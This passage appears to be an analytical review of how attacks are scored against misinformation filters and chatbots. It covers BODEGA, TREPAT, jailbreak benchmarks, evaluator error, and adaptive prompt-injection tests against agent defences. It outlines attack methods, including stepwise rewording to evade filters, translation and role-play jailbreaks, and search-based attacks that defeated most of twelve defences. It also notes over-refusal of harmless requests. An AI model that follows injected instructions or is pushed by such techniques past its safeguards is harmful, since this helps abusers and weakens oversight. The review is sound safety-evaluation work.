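Suppose that polling stations close at nine and a filter blocks the false message "Polling stations close at noon on Tuesday." One attack changes "noon" to "nine", which makes the message true. This takes three edits in a 42-character message, so the character similarity is 1 − 3/42, or 0.93. Another attack leaves the false message intact and adds 168 characters of weather forecast, so the similarity is 1 − 168/210, or 0.20.

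Suppose also that both versions get past the filter. The semantic similarities below are invented. The last column shows a simple alternative measure, which is 1 if the text gets past the filter and still tells readers that the polls close at noon.

| Attack | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score | Surviving message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Noon" becomes "nine" | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0 |
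| Added weather forecast | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1 |

BODEGA scores the first attack nine times higher than the padded message, although the first attack's message is now true and the filter correctly passed it. This ranking depends little on the invented numbers, because even with perfect semantic similarity the padded message would score only 0.20. ROCKET's tweets, with 180 added copies of "peace", would score even lower. If the original tweet had 80 characters, the 1,080 added characters would limit its score to about 0.07.

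Przybyła and colleagues include character similarity to give credit for changes that a reader may not notice, such as writing "call" as "ca||". But the character score penalises edits that keep the message intact, which are harmless to an attacker who only needs to deliver it.

### Results against four victim models

Przybyła and colleagues tested eight attacks. For each task, the table shows the attack with the highest score in the untargeted scenario, averaged over the four victim models. The last column is the average number of queries divided by the share of decisions changed.

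| Task | Best attack | Score | Decisions changed | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | BERT-Attack | 0.56 | 90% | 1,011 |
| Propaganda | Genetic attack | 0.49 | 84% | 1,055 |
| Fact-checking | BERT-Attack | 0.57 | 83% | 185 |
| Rumours | BERT-Attack | 0.25 | 62% | 1,387 |

On propaganda, BERT-Attack scored 0.46, close to the genetic attack, and needed only about 106 queries per success. Both attacks needed far more queries than an ordinary account could make before a platform restricted it.

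For each task, the researchers also checked by hand the 20 attacks by BERT-Attack on the BiLSTM that received the highest BODEGA scores. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of these were rumours and five were fact-checking examples. One attack changed "1986" to "1987" in a correct claim about the year of a film, which made the claim false, so the victim model's new decision was correct. Lower-scoring attacks may well include more failures.

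#### Larger victim models

The next table gives the highest score that any attack achieved against each victim model in the targeted scenario. A higher score means the model was easier to fool.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

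The BiLSTM, by far the smallest model, was the easiest to fool. Both Gemma models were easier to fool than BERT on three tasks, and Przybyła and colleagues suggest that smaller models may suit content filtering better. The evidence for this is weak. The larger Gemma was much harder to fool on partisan news, where the best attack needed 2,313 queries per article, compared with 754 for BERT. It was also harder to fool than BERT on propaganda in the untargeted scenario. The researchers trained the Gemma models differently, adjusting only a small part of each, so size was not the only difference. The results do show that a larger model can classify ordinary texts more accurately without being harder to fool.

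### InCrediblAE: people disagree with the score

In 2024, six teams entered InCrediblAE, a contest to design attacks for BODEGA. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The organisers added a fifth task, recognising tweets that support false claims about COVID-19. They also replaced the Gemma models with a version of RoBERTa that they had trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool.

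A team called OpenFact won with an average BODEGA score of 0.75, and TextTrojaners came second with 0.71. Both mainly replaced words. SINAI, which replaced letters with lookalike characters, came last with 0.35.

The organisers then took 100 successful attacks from each team, all against RoBERTa on the fact-checking task. Two people compared each altered text with the original and decided whether it preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. A third person settled disagreements. The table compares their verdicts with the automatic results for the same task and victim model. The last column is this report's own calculation, the product of the two columns before it.

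| Team | BODEGA score | Decisions changed | Meaning preserved, according to people | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Ranking the teams by how well people thought their attacks preserved meaning almost reverses the automatic ranking. This is partly because people saw only successful attacks, while BODEGA also counts failures, and SINAI's attack failed half the time. The last column accounts for failures, and the two teams with the highest BODEGA scores still come last in it.

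This is largely because of BLEURT, which gave TextTrojaners' successful attacks an average semantic similarity of 0.84 and SINAI's 0.89, although people accepted 7% of TextTrojaners' attacks and 99% of SINAI's. The organisers found that OpenFact's attack had changed key facts such as times and places. TextTrojaners' attack replaced words with others that fitted the context, whether or not they had the same meaning.

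The organisers chose fact-checking for this test because a single word can change the meaning of a claim, so word-level attacks might do better on whole news articles. Half the annotators were contestants, and agreement between the first two judges was moderate (kappa 0.52). The organisers also acknowledge that SINAI's 99% doesn't measure whether people would trust a message with oddly shaped letters. But the gap between 7% and 99% is much too large for these problems to explain.

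The contest also did little to encourage realistic query budgets. TextTrojaners' attack made more than 15,000 queries per Twitter thread against RoBERTa.

### Rewording with language models

Word-by-word attacks make so many queries partly because they test each word separately. A language model can suggest a complete rewording in one step. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, present an attack called TREPAT that uses this ability:

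1. Split the text into short fragments and have a language model rephrase each one, for example in a more informal style.
2. Break each rewording into separate changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in".
3. Try the changes alone and in combination, keeping the five versions that most reduce the victim model's confidence in its original decision.
4. Stop when the decision changes. If the changes run out first, rephrase the best version so far.

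A simpler version of TREPAT submits each rewording whole. The researchers allowed 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media sites accept 10 to 100 posts a day. This is much more realistic than an unlimited budget, although it treats rejected posts like any others. The BODEGA scores against BERT were as follows:

| Task | BERT-Attack | TREPAT | TREPAT, whole rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
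| Partisan news | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Propaganda | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Fact-checking | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Rumours | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

BERT-Attack scored 0.60 against BERT on partisan news when it had no query limit, using 648 queries per article. When limited to 50 queries, it used them all to identify which words mattered and never succeeded.

On the propaganda task, whole rewordings changed 56% of the decisions and BERT-Attack changed 35%, but BERT-Attack scored higher. Multiplying only the average confusion and semantic similarity scores gives about 0.30 for whole rewordings and 0.25 for BERT-Attack, so a benchmark without the character similarity score would probably have ranked whole rewordings above BERT-Attack.

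Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best older attack for each task and victim model. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's text as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. This shows that TREPAT preserves meaning better than the older attacks, but not how often it preserves meaning well enough. TREPAT still relies on confidence scores. The researchers kept this requirement deliberately, so that companies could test their filters with the attack but outsiders could not easily use it against them.

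#### Attacks that see only the decision

The claim-rewriting attack by Bethany and colleagues needs no confidence scores. An earlier paper, *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025), compares it with four older attacks under the same limit of ten queries. The older attacks need confidence scores, so they got them from a substitute model. Against the fact-checker from the AI search company Perplexity, TextFooler succeeded on 1.2% of claims and the new attack on 20.0%. Against ClaimBuster, an older fact-checking service, TextFooler succeeded on 23.9% and the new attack on 97.0%.

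For the ClaimBuster figure, the researchers counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer, so an attack could succeed by making a claim hard to match with ClaimBuster's evidence, without persuading the service that the claim was true. That might be enough for someone who only wants to avoid a "false" label. The researchers also found that simplifying a claim's text before checking it reduced the attack's effectiveness by up to 65%.

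More recent work extends these attacks to fact-checkers that search the web. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) reports that its attack, which rewrites claims, outperformed earlier attacks and transferred well from one system to another.

Rewording alone does much less damage. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model polish scientific claims as a researcher might, without searching for versions that would fool a fact-checker. They asked 11 models to check the claims against tables and figures, and most showed no significant drop in accuracy. But a more cautious tone made all 11 models 2 to 9 percentage points more likely to accept claims that the evidence refuted. Some of that shift may be reasonable, since "about 13%" is easier to support than "13%".

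### Measuring whether the false claim survives

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure much closer to the "surviving message" column in the invented example. Its program breaks a false claim into simple statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any important details such as a date. A rewrite is valid only if a reader could still recover every statement from it, but it may also add material. By this rule, AtomEval should accept the polling message with the weather forecast and reject the one that says "nine".

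Cen and colleagues took 400 false claims from FEVER, the dataset behind BODEGA's fact-checking task. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Mistral-7B rewrote each claim in five ways, with no feedback from the victim models. These four results show the range of outcomes:

| Rewriter and method | Victim model | Fooled the victim | Also passed a similarity filter | Fooled the victim and kept the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
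| Mistral-7B, omitting details | Gemma 7B | 78.4% | 32.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1, omitting details | Gemma 7B | 41.1% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B, complex rewriting | BERT | 90.0% | 60.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, complex rewriting | BERT | 57.1% | 55.3% | 51.7% |

In the first row, 294 of 375 rewrites fooled Gemma, but only one of those kept the false claim. In the second row, the similarity filter removed almost none of GPT-4.1's invalid rewrites. Which rewriter looks more dangerous also depends on whether an attack must keep the claim to count. With complex rewriting, Mistral-7B fooled BERT far more often than GPT-4.1 did, but GPT-4.1 produced more than three times as many successful attacks that kept the claim.

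AtomEval's verdicts matched human verdicts on 87.5% of 400 rewrites, and people rejected about a fifth of the rewrites it accepted. It also suits short factual claims much better than propaganda or partisan news, where the tone may convey the message.

Cen and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 to repair 40 rewrites that had fooled a victim model but lost the original claim. All 40 repaired versions passed AtomEval's check, but only nine still fooled the victim model. Most of these attacks had worked because they no longer made the false claim.

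## Counting successes against chatbots

Attacks on chatbots can also appear to succeed when the chatbot stops refusing but gives a useless answer. Researchers have to choose their own rules for whether to count this as a success.

### What replaces the label

A jailbreak usually has no original text to stay close to and no label to flip. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's problem as finding a prompt P such that

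JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

where G is a harmful goal, such as obtaining a phishing email, LLM(P) is the chatbot's answer, and JUDGE is the evaluator.

The formula puts no limit on P, so the arguments about similarity and visibility mostly don't apply. The difficulty is in deciding whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded, which is a matter of judgement whether the evaluator is a person, a list of phrases or another model. In a study of classifiers, a program can check with certainty that the label flipped, and the doubt is about whether the altered text is valid.

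### AdvBench and refusal phrases

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, a popular set of harmful material for testing jailbreaks. It contains 500 harmful strings and about 500 harmful requests (the widely used file has 520). An attack succeeds on a string if the chatbot outputs the exact text, which a program can check. It succeeds on a request if the chatbot makes a "reasonable attempt" to comply, which a person may have to judge.

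Some papers on jailbreaks confuse the 2023 AdvBench with the unrelated Advbench of 2022. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2022 paper as a source of harmful requests, but its list of sources shows 25 requests from the 2023 set and none from the 2022 set.

Human judgement is slow, so many studies instead searched each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted the attack as a success if they found none. But this method also counts an attack as a success if the chatbot misunderstands the request, changes the subject or writes nonsense without using one of these phrases. If the chatbot apologises first and then complies, the method counts the attack as a failure.

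One study, for example, reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and illustrated this with the beginning of an answer about making a bomb. Souly and colleagues later repeated the attack and found that the full answer told the user to plan the device, find materials, build it and test it, with no usable detail.

Chao and colleagues compared this shortcut with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 answers. It agreed with them only 56.0% of the time and counted 64.2% of the failures as successes. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, also found that changing the number of tokens the chatbot generated before its answer was cut off could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%.

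### Three standard tests

Three benchmarks from early 2024 tried to make results comparable.

| Benchmark | Harmful requests | What counts as success | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510, including 110 with images | A clear attempt to do what the request asks | A version of Llama 2 trained for the purpose |
| JailbreakBench | 100, plus 100 harmless ones on the same topics | Objectionable content that matches the request | Llama 3 with written instructions |
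| StrongREJECT | 313 | A score for how useful the answer is | A language model with a scoring guide, or a small trained model |

HarmBench and JailbreakBench also fix the length of answers, at 512 and 150 tokens respectively, and remove randomness from the chatbot's choice of words. Both forbid attackers from tuning their attacks on the final evaluator.

JailbreakBench includes harmless requests to test whether a chatbot is safe only because it refuses too much. One harmful request is for a business model for a fake charity, and the harmless request paired with it is about businesses that have misused donations. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

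JailbreakBench reports how many queries each attack makes but sets no limit. Against Llama 2, GCG made about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 3% of requests, while another attack made 25 queries per request and succeeded on 90%. The 25 leaves out the queries needed to prepare the attack's prompt template and starting point, much as ROCKET's averages left out its tuning.

#### The StrongREJECT score

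StrongREJECT's evaluator decides whether the chatbot refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, it calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

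Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers, took the median rating for each, and compared several evaluators against those medians. The last column shows how closely each evaluator's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Evaluator | Average overestimate (scale of 0 to 1) | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
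|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's scoring guide | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases therefore did worse than exaggerate every attack. It tended to rank the less useful attacks higher.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT measure different things despite their similar results here. If a user asks for malware and the chatbot writes code that doesn't work, HarmBench counts the attack as a success, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safeguards from its abilities. That suits a developer who wants to know whether safety training held. Someone estimating the harm to victims would care more about whether the answer was useful, though by that standard a chatbot can look safe only because it is incompetent.

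### Eight attacks and three evaluators

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much these choices matter. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time. They then applied three evaluators:

- a search for refusal phrases;
- a classifier that earlier researchers had trained on human preferences between answers;
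- Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, following StrongREJECT's scoring guide, with any score above 0.5 counting as a success.

The table averages their results over the three victim models, so each figure covers 150 cases.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
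| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (a fictional setting) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation is the best attack according to the first two evaluators and the worst according to the third. By Qwen3's scores, it did worse than making the request in plain English. The researchers read the 50 answers from Vicuna that a scoring model had selected and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. When asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, for example, Vicuna returned a sentence describing such a letter.

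Which evaluator is stricter depends on the attack. The trained classifier counted far more successes for translation than Qwen3 did, but none for DeepInception, where Qwen3 counted 56. The search for refusal phrases doesn't always give the highest figure either. On Vicuna, it counted 92% of the persuasion attacks as successes, while Qwen3 counted 100%.

That 100% is somewhat suspect because Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts and helped guide PAIR. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, but they didn't check Qwen3's verdicts against independent human labels. When an attack produced several answers, the classifier judged only one, chosen by another model, while Qwen3 scored them all and kept the highest score. The table therefore compares whole evaluation procedures, not just the evaluators.

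The researchers ran the experiment once and claim no statistical significance. With 50 requests, chance can easily shift a result by several percentage points, so the middle of each ranking is unreliable. But chance can't explain a difference as large as 144 versus 4 successes out of 150. The success rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, which are much larger than these three models.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

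Most studies count a request as a success if any attempt works. Suppose each attempt on a request has an independent probability p of succeeding. The chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K so, as with the spammer who sends 100 different messages, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, the result is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. A study that allows 90 attempts would therefore report a success rate about 60 times higher than one that allows a single attempt, even though the attack is the same.

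The formula applies to one request, and applying it to the average p of a whole set can give the wrong success rate. For example, two sets of 100 requests could both have an average p of 1%. In the first, every request has a 1% chance, so 90 attempts at each would succeed on about 60 of them. In the second, one request always works and the others never do, so the success rate stays at 1% however often the attacker tries.

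Nguyen and colleagues tested how the number of attempts affected results on Vicuna, with Qwen3 as the evaluator. In the main experiment, DeepInception got one answer per request, while the rewriting attack ran five searches that produced up to 25 answers in total. They then gave DeepInception five answers per request and limited the rewriting attack to one search with up to five answers.

| Arrangement | DeepInception | Rewriting |
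|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 64% |
| Revised | 66% | 16% |

The ranking reversed, but the researchers point out that the revision also gave rewriting fewer starting points, so the number of answers can't explain the whole change. If every request had started with the same 32% chance, five answers would have raised DeepInception's success rate to about 85%. The lower figure of 66% suggests that some requests were much harder than others, which fits the point about averages.

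#### Asking the same question 100 times

The researchers also sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without any attack, 100 times each. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.8, the default in the program they used to run the model. In the main experiment, all three evaluators had given these plain requests a success rate of 0% on Llama 2. After 100 attempts, the rate was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 80% by the trained classifier and 50% by Qwen3. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%.

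Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, so a single refusal is poor evidence that a model is safe. But an evaluator's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If it wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success on 39.5% of requests after 50 answers each, and on 63% after 100, even if no answer is harmful. If Qwen3 scored all 100 answers, a 1% error rate could therefore produce a higher success rate than the 50% its scores gave. The manual reading makes it unlikely that errors explain most of the result, but the reader had no written criteria.

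As with text filters, this much repetition is easier with a downloaded model than with a company's own service.

### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. For example, a new drug isn't shown to be better than an old one if a larger share of patients survived two years on the new drug than survived three years on the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak research often makes this sort of comparison.

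Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates against Llama 2 of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. The new method generated 392 answers per request, eight from each of 49 settings, while GCG generated one. If each answer has a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone could raise the success rate. They used 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which had reported a 31% success rate against Llama 2-7B for plain requests with one answer each. Generating 50 answers to each plain request, at a high temperature, raised the rate to 83%. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different evaluators, so the figures aren't strictly comparable,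 but a jailbreak should at least beat plain requests when both get 50 attempts.

They also found that raising the temperature hardly changed the success rate for single answers, which stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures. It did raise the rate for the best of 49 answers. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of success on each attempt, and therefore a large chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

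#### Evaluators that err more on some models

An evaluator can make two equally safe chatbots look different. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the evaluator recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. The expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose the true attack success rate, α, is 50% for two chatbots, and the evaluator judges 80% of each chatbot's answers correctly. For chatbot A, the evaluator counts 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. For chatbot B, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. Chatbot B looks more dangerous only because the evaluator makes different mistakes on its answers.

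Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their evaluators often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this error with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report an evaluator's accuracy separately for each chatbot and each attack.

### Comparing the evaluators

Two studies from 2026 compare evaluators on the same human-labelled answers but disagree sharply about StrongREJECT. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluators on two datasets, using the same version of Qwen for the five that need a general language model. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, came first on both datasets. StrongREJECT came second and HarmBench third.

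One of the datasets came from *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, excluding obvious refusals, and people labelled 73 of them as successes. The two studies report F1 scores, which are high only if an evaluator finds most of the real successes and raises few false alarms. StrongREJECT's F1 was 85.0% when Qwen applied the scoring guide. *JailMeter* had used GPT-4o mini to apply it and got 37.5%, because that version found only about a quarter of the successes.

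Mu concludes that an evaluator's design matters, apart from the model that runs it. The conflicting results for StrongREJECT suggest that the model can matter at least as much, although the studies also used different temperature settings. Readers therefore can't judge an evaluator's accuracy from the name "StrongREJECT" alone. The same is true of HarmBench's classifier, which agreed with people 93.2% of the time in HarmBench's own test but 78.3% in JailbreakBench's, where it wrongly flagged many harmless examples.

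Accuracy is a poor measure of an evaluator on this dataset because most of the answers are failures. An evaluator built on Llama Guard, a moderation model, found none of the 73 successes and still scored 77.9%. StrongREJECT scored only 80.9% in the same test.

Human labels don't resolve this either, because they depend on the definition the annotators used. Huang and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it was complete and addressed the user's intent, while in Mu's other dataset, partly successful answers also counted. Each dataset also came from a team that had designed one of the evaluators, but JADES still beat JailMeter on JailMeter's own data in Mu's test.

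### Whether the answers would help anyone

Even a perfect evaluator can't make up for a poor set of requests. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions. Researchers had chosen the 50 requests in the Nguyen study partly to remove near-duplicates, but three still concern bombs or homemade explosives, three concern hacking government databases, and four are for fake news. Most of the 50 are one vague sentence, whereas someone planning a fraud would probably tell the chatbot about the victim, the bank and what had already failed.

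Other requests aren't clearly harmful. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues include one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the "political activities" category, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took this as evidence that OpenAI's ban was failing. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for one, might for seven, and would not for two.

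HarmBench makes some of its requests more realistic by adding context. One gives a voter's age, job and hobbies and asks for a personalised email with a false claim about election fraud. To check whether a chatbot's help would add anything, one of the researchers spent ten minutes trying to fulfil each of 20 requests with Google. This worked for 50% of the sample from AdvBench and for none of HarmBench's requests with context. This small, one-person test suggests that many "successes" on AdvBench only give users what they could quickly find themselves.

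StrongREJECT accepts this limitation on purpose. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that evaluators could check the facts and researchers could publish the answers safely. A full score shows that the chatbot answered a forbidden question well, but not that it made a crime easier.

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful questions even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best stopped other models from refusing tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions. An attacker who needs working code may therefore gain little from a jailbreak that garbles the request, even if it always prevents a refusal.

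The requests in the three standard benchmarks are based largely on companies' usage policies, and none of the benchmarks uses a representative record of what harmful users ask. The results therefore show how well a chatbot follows those policies on the chosen examples. What counts as help also depends on the request. A threatening letter can cause harm as soon as somebody sends it, whereas instructions for a weapon are dangerous only if they work, and rating an answer as specific and convincing doesn't test whether the instructions work.

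## Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

When a benchmark stores its attacks, developers build their defences after the attacks are written, and the attacks don't change in response. A real attacker acts after the defence is in place, sees what it blocks and tries something else. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it is designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence under test.

AdvGLUE and NoisyHate are fixed sets of texts. Advbench and BODEGA rerun their attacks against each victim model, so the texts depend on that model's decisions, but nobody redesigns the attacks when a developer adds a spelling corrector.

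Suppose a developer learns that "mo.ron" gets past a filter and adds a rule that removes full stops inside words. The filter now blocks every stored example of the trick and scores 100%, but "mo-ron" still gets through.

### How stored attacks lose their value

Many developers also build defences from known attacks, for example by training a model to resist them, and hope the model will generalise to new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that partial generalisation is useful in most of machine learning but much less so in security, where the attacker looks for the cases the training missed.

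Even a well-chosen test set goes out of date, because it contains attacks that worked on the models of its time and developers can train later models on it. Most of the recent evidence concerns prompt injection against agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the stored attacks in early prompt-injection benchmarks had stopped working on the leading new models by mid-2025.

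*AgentDojo* (2024), one of those benchmarks, began with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how it works. An agent does office work, banking, travel booking or team messaging in a simulated environment. The benchmark hides an instruction where outside text would naturally appear, such as in an email. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent carried out the instruction, which might be to transfer money. This avoids the disagreements between evaluators that are a problem in jailbreak research.

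The AgentDojo paper describes its attacks as relatively simple and invites others to add better ones. The benchmark's situations therefore stay useful longer than its attacks, and researchers still use them to test new attackers. The supplied attacks don't adapt to feedback, so they have no query budget or reward.

The environment is still much simpler than a real inbox or bank account, and Rando and colleagues note that adding realistic tasks is expensive. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer environment, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful. An agent therefore can't do well by ignoring every instruction it reads.

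### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published new tests of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers followed each paper's test procedure and added some benchmarks, but chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Some attacks were automated searches, and others came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

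The automated attacks had the following success rates:

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
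| A check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed every time; 76% to 95% for MELON |

Meta SecAlign gives the clearest comparison because the setting stayed the same. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's stored attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and an adaptive search raised the rate to 96%. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with access to its paper and code.

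On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because a case counted as a success if any one of them solved it.

These results refute the claims of near-total protection, but they don't show how much trouble an ordinary criminal would have. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how much computing each attack needed, so a defence that took a day of computing to break would still count as broken. Their search also used the detectors' confidence scores, which outsiders rarely see. Because the defences were tested on different benchmarks, the rates can't be used to rank them. The researchers accept that detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

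### How much depends on the tester

Researchers can test image classifiers with automated attacks that take little compute and find weaknesses more reliably than any person does. No equivalent exists for language models. Rando and colleagues point out that the best attacks on these models often come from human experts, so a defence may survive an adaptive test only because the tester wasn't skilled enough. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so someone who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different system.

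Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much the attacker's ability matters. They built 100 simulated tasks in which the attacker tries to make an agent use a tool unrelated to its job, for example to record a health measurement while booking a tutor. The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and have up to 320 attempts per task. The table shows the share of tasks on which each Gemini model resisted every attempt.

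| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

The strongest attacker, with its full budget, succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon on about a third of the tasks, but a tester with only the weakest attacker would have concluded that the model was immune.

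The strongest attacker normally started each task with a fixed list of strategies, and Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted it on 34% of tasks. When the attacker instead started with an empty list and could add what it learned from each success, the model resisted it on 5%. Tests that make the attacker start over on every task can therefore greatly underestimate an attacker that learns from one task to the next.

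The setting favoured the attacker in other ways too. The agents received a numerical score for every attempt, with partial credit for near misses, and the researchers had switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. Most of the goals were harmless because Kurakin and colleagues wanted to test whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. But a model might resist a request to steal money more firmly than a request to record a pulse.

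A smaller experiment suggests that such choices matter a lot. With the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted about 11% of the simulated tasks over 150 attempts. It resisted 74 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios when the attacker had 25 attempts and Google's outer defences were on. The two tests differed in tasks, budget and defences, so we can't attribute the gap to any one of them.

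Outsiders would struggle to repeat this work because most researchers who build adaptive attackers withhold the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one attacker that was open and reproducible, and it broke 2 of the same 80 scenarios. An independent tester who relied on it would get a reassuring result that is weak evidence of safety against stronger attackers.

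### Competitions with live defences

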